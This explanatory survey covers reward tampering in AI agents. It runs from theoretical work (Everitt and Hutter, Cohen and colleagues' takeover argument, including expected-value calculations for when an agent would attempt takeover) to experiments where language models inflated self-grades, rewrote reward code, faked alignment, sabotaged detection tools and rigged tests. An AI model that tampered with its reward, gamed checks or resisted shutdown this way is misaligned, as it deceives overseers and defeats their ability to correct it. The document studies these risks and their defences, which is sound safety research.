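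This design needs the same three assumptions as the agent that protects its function, and it also requires the user's corrections to work the same way in the real and imagined cases. Even then, the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. If a robot breaks a vase and its owner then makes the reward function stricter about vases, the robot might disregard the change, because the owner would not have made it if the robot had stayed by the owner's side and broken nothing. Everitt and Hutter suggest making such agents ignore future changes to the learning process itself when they plan. The user could then switch off the learning if it went wrong, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

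### Faking the input

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. In another version of the gridworld, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles. The function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to tape a picture of a diamond over part of the lens, and the picture stays there when the agent moves. A standard agent gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with these pictures and then walking to the goal area.

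If an agent and its reward function share a camera, the agent has somewhat less reason to fake the view, because it may lose information it needs. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fake that camera's view and keep a clear view for itself.

In theory, a reward function based on everything the agent has seen and done could solve the problem by rewarding only one approved sequence of moves. In this grid, the sequence is to step up, step right and stop. But a designer who already knows the right moves could program them directly.

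In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed the more practical solution of calculating the reward from the agent's own estimate of where things are. A diamond taped to the agent's lens need not change that estimate, because the agent can clear the lens later and has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see then.

But the reward function must read the estimate correctly, or the agent may be able to game it. Retraining can also change what an estimate means. Suppose the numbers (0.9, 0.1) mean that an object is probably on the left, but after retraining they mean it is probably on the right. An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may have a reason to prevent its retraining, while an agent that ignores them does not. The same choice between the two kinds of agent arises with the reward function.

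The solution also depends on the estimate being accurate. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model would have much simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. That is true of large errors, but an agent that is wrong only about whether a task is complete could be otherwise competent.

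Everitt and Hutter combine these designs into an agent that, under their assumptions, has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or the input. The result holds however capable the agent becomes. They don't expect the same of isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. But the result is about agents that actually maximise the objective their designers gave them, and it doesn't help designers choose a good reward function.

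### Which part of the world is the reward function

In the first gridworld, the tiles that hold the two numbers count as a reward function only because Everitt and Hutter label them that way. Without the label, the same grid is a puzzle with a switch that makes diamonds valuable, and using the switch is good play. The agent's moves and rewards are the same in both descriptions. Everitt and Hutter accept that nobody can identify reward function tampering from a standard problem description, which lists only states, actions and rewards.

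Outside gridworlds too, whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designer labels as part of the reward process. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. This is tampering if the user's original tastes define the task, but good performance if the task is to please the user as he is on any given day. A proof that an agent has no reason to tamper therefore covers only what the designer labeled, and doesn't rule out manipulating the user's tastes if the designer left them out of the reward process.

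REALab is a simulator that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. Pushing one block falsifies the reward until the program next writes a value, while pushing the other, from which the program measures, falsifies it permanently. Kumar and colleagues say that tampering can be hard to define even when particular cases seem clear, but in their simulator researchers can at least count how often it happens. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), a standard agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes.

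### Corrupt rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which Everitt and others published in 2017, does without the label. It compares the reward an agent observes with the true reward and does not ask why they differ. In each state $s$, a corruption function $C_s$ turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ into the observed one:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The definition of corrupt reward covers the boat race, where the boat scores highly in the lagoon while getting nowhere. It also covers a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it full reward, and an agent that deliberately takes over its reward process. The model's results therefore apply to gaming, sensor faults and tampering, but a designer can't use the model to decide whether to rewrite the scoring rule, waterproof the sensor or protect the computer.

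The paper's first result is that no agent can solve the problem without some assumption about the corruption. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward $\dot r$ becomes $1 - \dot r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step.

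Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy would earn 90 and the worst 10, and that the same is therefore true in the mirror world. The agent's totals in the two worlds add up to 100, so in at least one of them it earns no more than 50 and falls at least 40 short of the best. The largest possible shortfall is 80, and in general any policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest possible one. The robot's high reward in the shower might be false, but so might its reward for baking a cake, and the robot can't tell from anything it observes whether either one is.

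Limiting the corruption does not solve the problem by itself. An agent may settle permanently in a corrupt state even if it knows that only a few states are corrupt, can move freely and has plenty of good states to choose from. This applies both to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that treats it only as evidence of the true reward, because neither can find out which states are corrupt. Direct learning could have the same problem, since it also relies on evidence that might be corrupt.

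The paper illustrates the problem with a 25-tile grid. Some goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilisers averaged true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77.

A better solution is to let the agent learn about the rewards of states it is not in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in room A and 1 in room B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 if B is corrupt, or both 1 if A is corrupt. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each room, and gets 0 for A and 1 for B each time, it knows that these are the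 true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* calls this decoupled feedback and proves that it works if the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state that is certain not to be corrupt or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. With $2q + 1$ observations, at most $q$ are false, so the majority is right. The showering robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really worth so much. It could also learn from stories, which can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere, or from careful evaluations after it returns to the laboratory.

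Watching a person act is less reliable, because the agent mostly learns about situations it could soon reach. The paper constructs a case with two states. The agent always misperceives the person's actions in one of them and wrongly concludes that the person prefers to be there, and nothing it can see from the other state corrects the mistake.

The theorem applies to faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a sensor that fails in the shower, but not to a person who misjudges the shower wherever the robot asks about it. It also offers little protection when the corruption moves with the agent. A robot with a picture taped over its lens gets false information in the kitchen as well as in the shower, so taking a majority of its observations doesn't help. The robot needs a place where its information can't be corrupted this way, such as a laboratory where somebody checks the lens.

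## Why control of reward might require control of the world

A robot with a picture taped over its lens does little harm if its owner can remove the picture. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to prevent anyone from ever doing so. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter wrote that humanity would probably not survive such an agent.

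### A box that is never wrong

The main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world and give them to the agent from the start, as they could with the rules of chess, so the agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

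By assumption, the box makes no random errors, leaves out nothing that people value, and stays accurate however hard the agent optimises. The catastrophes that Russell, Bostrom and Christiano describe all start from a flawed objective, and here there isn't one. If the agent maximised the number on the box, it would make the world as good as possible.

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that the boat race can mislead people because it suggests that a designer who thought carefully enough about the reward would avoid the problem. But however good the reward is, it has to reach the agent through something physical, which the agent may be able to interfere with.

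The agent's past experience fits at least two models of where reward comes from. In the distal model, reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, reward is the number the camera reads, which is a step closer to the agent. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so the agent can't tell from its records which model is right.

The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model with a piece of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the distal model and from then on tries to maximise what the camera sees. No similar test could refute the proximal model, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera.

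The same problem arises if people take the place of the box. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent gets reward when its camera detects a smile, and it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

Designers might try to rule out the proximal model during training by covering the camera a few times and pressing a button to signal that those rewards don't count. But the agent could then conclude that reward is the number the camera sees unless somebody presses the button, and this model fits the evidence just as well. Cohen thinks that moves like this might eventually make the proximal model so complicated that an agent would dismiss it, and would like other researchers to investigate whether they would.

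### The six assumptions

Cohen defends the argument's assumptions one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simpler words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
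3. An advanced agent probably doesn't have a strong initial bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little, according to both of them.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

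The first four lead to tampering, and the last two are needed to get from tampering to takeover.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess what earns points in each game, test its guesses, and use what it has learned. Cohen concludes that an agent that is good at getting reward in many settings must be trying to get it, though some critics deny that training produces agents that want reward.

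The next three assumptions work together, because whether a test is worthwhile depends on how much reward the agent gives up to run it, how plausible the proximal model is, and how long the agent can use the answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that honest work earns 0.6 per period and that the agent gives up one period's reward to run the test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can earn 1 per period afterwards, a gain of 0.4. Over a thousand periods the gain is 400, so the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability of more than 0.6/400, or 0.15 percent. An agent that considered the distal model a billion times more likely wouldn't run the test. Nor would an agent that cared only about the test and the one period after it, since it would give up 0.6 to gain at most 0.4.

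### Why the chess player is an exception

Cohen doesn't expect a program that has only seen chessboards to tamper with its reward, however well it plays. In the distal model, reward comes from winning at chess. The proximal model has to describe a planet with a computer on it, a simulated game inside the computer, and a memory cell that records who won. The proximal model is so much more complicated that a rational agent would ignore it, contrary to the third assumption. The program would also struggle to test the proximal model, because it can only move pieces. It would have to use its choice of pawn moves to send some kind of message to the people watching.

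An agent that works in the real world must already represent computers and cameras, so the proximal model requires it to represent little more. Cohen also expects developers to build many advanced agents on models that have already learned a great deal about the world.

Some valuable work resembles chess. Cohen gives the examples of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. In both cases, people noticed that a small artificial problem had useful solutions and set a program to work on it. Cohen replies that a very advanced agent would be better than people at finding such problems, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. But they might still choose confinement if they thought it was safer.

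### Why the agent would not sit quietly

An agent that tampers with its reward may seem harmless. Once it has put a 1 in front of its camera, its reward is as high as it can be, and it might just stay there, as Olds's rats stayed at the lever without endangering the laboratory.

Cohen replies that if the agent only changes its reward, people will probably notice that it has stopped working and switch it off, and it will get no more reward. An agent that maximises reward over a long time can predict this, so it has a reason to tamper only if it also keeps people from intervening. Unlike a drug addict, it would plan just as well after it started tampering as before.

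People are the most obvious risk to the camera, but a comet or a cosmic ray might also damage it. Cohen points out that if an agent can raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent, it will do so. Nothing in the agent's objective penalizes energy use, even when an enormous effort brings an improvement so tiny that people would consider it a waste. A designer could subtract energy use from the reward, but the agent would learn about the subtraction through the same camera.

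Ring and Orseau connected the delusion box with self-preservation, and Cohen and colleagues later added the claim that protecting something can use unlimited resources. According to Cohen and Hutter, the agent would therefore compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth", including the energy people need to grow food.

An off-switch might not help, even if designers built the agent to plan as if nobody would ever press it. Cohen argues that such an agent could still create a helper to protect its reward, because a good plan would keep working if communication failed. Switching off the original agent would then leave the helper running.

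### What a longer horizon is worth

How much an agent gains from security depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an agent that has tampered with its reward gets 1 per period, and in each period there is a chance $p$ that it loses control of the reward process for good. A discount factor $g$ says how much the agent values a reward one period later compared with the same reward now. The expected value of its position is then

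$$V = 1 + g(1-p) + g^2(1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - g(1-p)}.$$

| Chance of loss per period | Value at $g = 0.999$ | Value at $g = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 2.00 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 2.00 |
| 0.001% | 990 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 |

Reducing the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the far-sighted agent's position more than five times as valuable. The short-sighted agent would give up less than 2 percent of a single period's reward for the same reduction.

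The calculation supports Cohen's claim that the far-sighted agent always gains from more security, but it also shows how quickly the gains shrink. Reducing the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 percent adds 81, and the next tenfold reduction adds only 9. An agent will still take these small gains if it gives up nothing to get them, but it may stop if getting them is risky. Cohen accepts something like this in the interview, saying that an agent almost certain of full reward forever has less reason to try things that have never been done, such as taking its own computer apart. Everyone dies only if the agent still gains security from using the last of the energy that people live on.

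Taking over the world is also risky. Suppose people would probably leave a quiet tampering agent alone for some time, so its risk of losing control is 1 percent per period. A successful takeover would reduce this to 0.1 percent, and a failed one would end its rewards immediately. At $g = 0.999$, staying quiet is worth 91 and success is worth 500, so the agent should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 91/500, or about 18 percent. At $g = 0.5$, the chance would have to be above 99 percent.

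If people could credibly promise to leave the far-sighted agent alone, so that its risk was only 0.1 percent, and a takeover would reduce that to 0.01 percent, the agent would need a 55 percent chance of success. Such promises might therefore deter an agent that was unsure of winning, but not the kind Cohen has in mind, which is certain to win. The essay uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable of taking over the world. Cohen doesn't expect an agent that is only as capable as a human to be that dangerous, except by helping to create more advanced AI.

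How far-sighted a discount factor makes an agent depends on the length of a period. With $g = 0.999$, the agent's discounted rewards add up to at most 1,000 times the maximum reward for one period. A thousand periods last about 17 minutes if each is a second, and almost three years if each is a day. A discount factor very close to 1 may therefore be harmless in a system that acts many times a second.

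### Other agents as guards

People might use other advanced AI systems to stop a takeover. Cohen argues that this would fail if those systems also want to control their own rewards. The most advanced agent could offer to arrange maximal reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could make a similar bargain, because the same defences, against comets for example, would protect both.

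But the guards would have to believe the offer. An agent that no longer needs its allies might not spend energy on their rewards, and guards clever enough to be useful could foresee that. Designers could also reward one agent for thwarting another. Cohen thinks this balance would be unstable, because a single failure at any time could decide the contest. This objection is stronger if designers rely on guards forever than if they use them briefly while looking for something better.

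### Agents that look only a little way ahead

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid their conclusion, each of which makes at least one assumption false. One is myopia, in which the agent maximises only its next few rewards. The test with the paper then takes up much of the time the agent cares about, so it is no longer a small sacrifice. The agent also gains almost nothing from long-term security (see the table).

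Cohen has two doubts about making agents myopic, so that they maximise reward only over a short horizon. Many people will want agents that can plan for the long term, and it's hard to say how short the horizon has to be. An agent that maximises reward over the next hour can't take over the world in that time, but if it could break the clock that ends the hour, it could go on collecting reward. Designers would therefore have to estimate how long breaking the clock would take and set a shorter horizon.

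Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, proposed combining a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room, and the agent tries to maximize only the rewards it gets before the door opens. It can still learn from all its earlier sessions, because the short horizon limits its planning and not its memory. They proved that the agent learns to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor. Given a further assumption, which they tested empirically, it also eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward.

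This design targets the fifth assumption, because there may be a theoretical argument that the agent can't interfere with its reward from inside the room. It could still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, which Cohen considers bad but not disastrous. The outside world benefits only from what the operator understands and remembers. Cohen expects few developers to go to this much trouble unless the law requires physical containment or they are trying to avoid one of the paper's assumptions.

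### Agents that copy people

Cohen would prefer developers to build only imitation learners, which predict what a person would do and then do it. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did would have made an obvious prediction error. But a perfect imitator is only as capable as the people it copies, and developers want systems that are more capable than people.

Developers could let an agent pursue reward while keeping it close to an imitator, as quantilisers and the KL penalty in language-model training do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail. In a new situation, a good imitator's predictions of what a person would do are uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would ever take, and the agent can then choose one of them.

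Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to the person following some simple plan for maximising reward from now on. If the agent follows that plan with certainty, the KL divergence over its whole lifetime is at most $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 14. The total doesn't keep growing, because the longer the agent follows the plan, the higher the probability the imitator assigns to it continuing. A lifetime limit of 14 would therefore permit the plan, even if the people being copied would never have considered it.

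Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that favours simple explanations. After any simple event that has never happened before, an agent can get nearly the highest possible reward without moving far from the imitator. The bound doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the imitator was trained on. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly. Because no computer could run these imitators exactly, the researchers also trained a language model with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to its original version. The trained model exploited the original's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, and the researchers describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

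They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, instead of spreading its probability over everything it can't rule out. In theory this avoids the problem, but they couldn't test it because nobody has a practical version yet.

### Agents that fear the unfamiliar

Risk aversion could make the second assumption false, because a pessimistic agent may avoid an experiment that a risk-neutral one would run. In an earlier design by Cohen and Hutter, the agent keeps several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. At least one model will probably predict disaster for an unprecedented plan. If every plan looks bad, a human mentor acts instead, and the agent learns from what happens. The agent should eventually do at least as well as its mentor, but how much better it can do depends on how willing it is to try anything new.

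*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a very negative reward, $-L$, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has much to lose and little to gain from trying anything unfamiliar.

For example, suppose the agent gets 0.9 per period and considers a new scheme that would, from then on, bring either 1 or the worst possible reward. If the worst is 0, the scheme is worth trying when the chance of failure is below 10 percent. If the worst is −99, the chance has to be below 0.1 percent. Whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.

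Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor almost all the time, and that it will not be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event. For example, if no mentor ever covers the camera, and a short enough program can recognise when a camera is covered, the agent won't cover it either. The second guarantee doesn't extend to harms that take a long program to recognise, or to harms that a mentor has already caused.

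The design would also take up a lot of the mentors' time. They step in at random to show the agent what it might be missing, and although this becomes rarer over time, each turn has to be long enough to cover the agent's horizon. With the schedule in the main theorem, mentors would still be acting about a third of the time around the trillionth step if the discount factor were 0.999, compared with less than 0.1% of the time if it were 0.5. The design therefore takes the least mentor time for short-sighted agents, which need it least. Other schedules might do better, and the agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly.

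### Agents that infer what people want

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, works out what they were trying to achieve, and then pursues that goal. This seems to avoid the problem, because the agent receives no reward that it could falsify.

But the agent has to see people's actions somehow, so the same two kinds of model are possible. People may have acted as they did because of the good effects on the world, or so that the machine would record human-like actions, which also happened every time. An agent that believed the second explanation would have a reason to take control of the machine and feed it such recordings. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this explanation than the one about the camera, but doesn't think designers can count on that.

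Cohen has a similar doubt about Everitt and Hutter's remedies for faked inputs, which in Cohen's view require designers to supply an accurate model of the world by hand.

### Which assumptions bear the most weight

In the essay, written for a prize competition on AI risk, Cohen made deliberately optimistic estimates of how likely each assumption is to fail. By these estimates, the second, third and fourth are the weakest. Cohen gave a 40 percent chance that the second fails for at least 40 percent of the advanced agents in question, a 25 percent chance that the third fails for at least 35 percent of them, and a 30 percent chance that the fourth fails for at least 30 percent.

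The essay also acknowledges a gap in the original argument, which assumes that the agent can run the test and would lose little by doing so. An agent that knows it will never see another reward can't run the test. It would have to hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera and protecting it, while also trying to raise the number on the box. That might be good for people, since that number tracks how good the world is. Cohen places Everitt's counterfactual agent in the same family and considers it one of the more promising designs. It judges its plans by what it would have learned about reward under a harmless policy. However, such agents can learn less about their goal as they go along.

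Cohen's overall estimate was that catastrophe has at least a 39 percent chance, because the chances of several ways to survive, such as laws that prevent anyone from building dangerous agents, added up to 61 percent. Only 10 points of that total come from the possibility that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to the argument happens to violate at least one of its assumptions. Someone who put that possibility at 40 percent and kept the other figures would get a 9 percent chance of catastrophe. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to how often all the assumptions hold for the agents people build.

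The third assumption seems the most important for tampering, because it depends on how designers train an agent and what the agent already believes. It is also the hardest to check by reasoning alone. Cohen compares an agent that dismisses the proximal model to a dogmatic person, who would do badly at many other things. But an agent could be open-minded about almost everything and still have a strong bias on this one point, especially if its designers had worked to produce that bias.

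How far ahead the agent plans matters at least as much to the takeover argument as the last two assumptions. Cohen limits the conclusion to agents that plan over the long term, but doesn't include this condition in the numbered list. The fifth assumption tends to overstate what the agent could do, since people often can't prove that something is impossible even when it is. Cohen also calls an agent sufficiently advanced only if it could take over the world, so the argument better supports the claim that such an agent would have a motive to do so than the claim that anyone will build one.

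An agent too weak to get away with tampering has a reason not to try. Cohen says in the interview that people would switch off such an agent as soon as it did anything that looked bad, so bad behaviour would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. If that is right, good behaviour by a weaker agent that understands its situation is little evidence of what a stronger one would do.

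## Experiments in which trained systems tampered with their reward

The argument by Cohen and colleagues ends with an agent that can take over the world, but its first step, from maximising reward to tampering with it, doesn't require such a capable agent. Researchers have studied tampering in small language models, gridworld agents and the strongest models on the market. In some experiments, they deliberately gave a system the chance to tamper. In others, they were measuring something else and found that a model had altered the code that scored it.

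### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly use language models' judgements of their own answers in training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines what happens when such a judgement is the reward. It starts with a lemma that resembles the result about rewiring in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, but also gives the size of the loss from honest work. Suppose that tampering always brings the maximum reward of 1, while work on the task brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. If $Q(a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$, then

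$$Q(\text{tamper}) - Q(\text{work}) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

An agent that can always get the maximum reward of 1 by tampering loses reward whenever it works honestly, and it can never make up the loss later. If honest work earns at most 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 with each step of it. This is true however little the agent values later rewards, so a short horizon may weaken its reason to take over the world without removing its reason to tamper. But the argument relies on the strong assumptions that tampering is possible in every situation and never penalized.

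The researchers then trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds in each of three conditions. In the control condition, an external score was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score was still the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

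When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The low accuracy is unsurprising, because the selfgrade condition didn't reward good summaries. Grade inflation, the average grade minus accuracy, is more informative. For summaries it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't, so separating the grade from the reward removed only about 40 percent of the inflation. On the other tasks, where right and wrong answers are clearer, models in the honest condition showed almost no inflation.

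Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. Their score counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly.

A model can also tamper with its reward while doing the task. Mistral got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right in the selfgrade condition and still inflated its grades.

This tampering was very easy because the researchers had given the model direct control of the number, so it didn't have to change any code or get past any protection. The researchers warn that more capable models might inflate their grades more subtly, or inflate them even when the grade isn't the reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy them.

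### A satisfaction signal the agent can fill by itself

In the selfgrade condition, tampering was the best way to get reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a case in which abandoning the task for tampering is a mistake even by the agent's own reward. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, it receives a satisfaction signal that is supposed to help it learn. It has three needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs can grow over time, and the agent earns reward by relieving them. If $D$ is the combined level of need, the signal pays out any fall in $D$ and subtracts any rise, so over a whole episode it adds up to

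$$D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}} \le D_{\text{start}} = 0.75.$$

As with potential-based shaping, the agent can't collect unlimited reward by repeating the same steps.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is tampering, because it changes the levels used to calculate the reward. Even with the reset, an agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and reaching the goal. The best strategy therefore includes a little tampering but still solves the task.

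The trained agents rarely found it. The table gives the number of training runs, out of 20, in which the agent learned to reach the goal in one version of the experiment.

| What the agent trained on | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and satisfaction signal, no reset | 20 |
| The same, with a free reset | 1 |
| The same, with a reset that costs 0.01 | 3 |
| The same, with a reset that costs 0.1 | 20 |

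The signal helped the agent a lot until the agent could reset its needs itself, and then the signal was worse than none. Across four versions of the experiment, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none with it. A probable reason is that resets kept the needs so low that picking up the key or opening the door relieved almost nothing, so the signal no longer guided the agent towards the goal.

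In the version shown in the table, these agents used the free reset on about 6 percent of steps, whereas an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would have used it on 14 percent, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. Their behaviour stayed close to random throughout, and Metoyer prefers to say that they failed to learn the task. The comparison with no signal at all comes from one task and one setting of the learning algorithm. With another setting, agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded either.

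The agents could also game the task by dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. In the first task, when needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents without the reset settled into doing this, although it earned them less than reaching the goal. No agent in the second task kept it up. In these experiments, the harm from the reset carried over to a new task more reliably than gaming did.

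A better-chosen reward didn't solve the problem. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a computer search to find the needs that most helped agents learn. Agents trained with the resulting reward on the key-and-door task averaged 83 percent success over training. When a free reset was available, which it had not been during the search, the average fell to 14 percent.

### From flattery to rewriting the reward code

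In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns minor forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. It could earn reward in an early task by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to change.

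The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of those cases it also changed tests that would have revealed what it had done. A model that had not gone through the series did not tamper with its reward in any of 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so the difference was not due to chance.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that neither retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks nor adding training in harmless behaviour eliminated the tampering. They also point out that ordinary training might never include such a series of tasks. The experiment is good evidence that gaming can lead to tampering, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens.

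### How cheating spreads

A later Anthropic experiment was closer to ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to earn reward by making the tests report success whether or not its program worked. This is tampering because the tests produced the reward.

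Surprisingly, the model also faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code, including code for the study itself, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in about 12 percent of cases. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

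Preventing the model from cheating worked, and so did safety training that covered more varied situations. A third, odder remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It kept cheating, but this mostly no longer led to other misbehaviour. One explanation is that the model had been learning from its cheating that it was the kind of system that defies its developers, and the instruction made cheating compatible with good behaviour. If that is right, the harm depends partly on whether the model associates cheating with defiance.

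Taylor and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on low-stakes reward hacks led to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

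Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that were based on six leading models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

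Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Agents also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

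These agents were gaming an automated check, so the experiments don't show whether reward tampering would spread in the same way. But they weaken the argument that early failures are harmless because people will find and repair them, since people may correctly reject one agent's work and still have to deal with all the agents that saw it.

### Tampering that nobody set out to produce

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tampering while measuring how well models write software and do AI research. Most of the examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 replaced the program that judged its work with one that always reported success. In another, it changed how the scoring program compared answers so that anything it submitted counted as correct.

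In another example, OpenAI's o3 combined tampering with gaming. It was asked to write a fast program, which the scoring system would time and check for a correct answer. Instead of calculating the answer, o3's program looked up the one the scoring system had already calculated. This was gaming, because the answer was correct and the system was right to accept it. The program also interfered with the timing, which was tampering.

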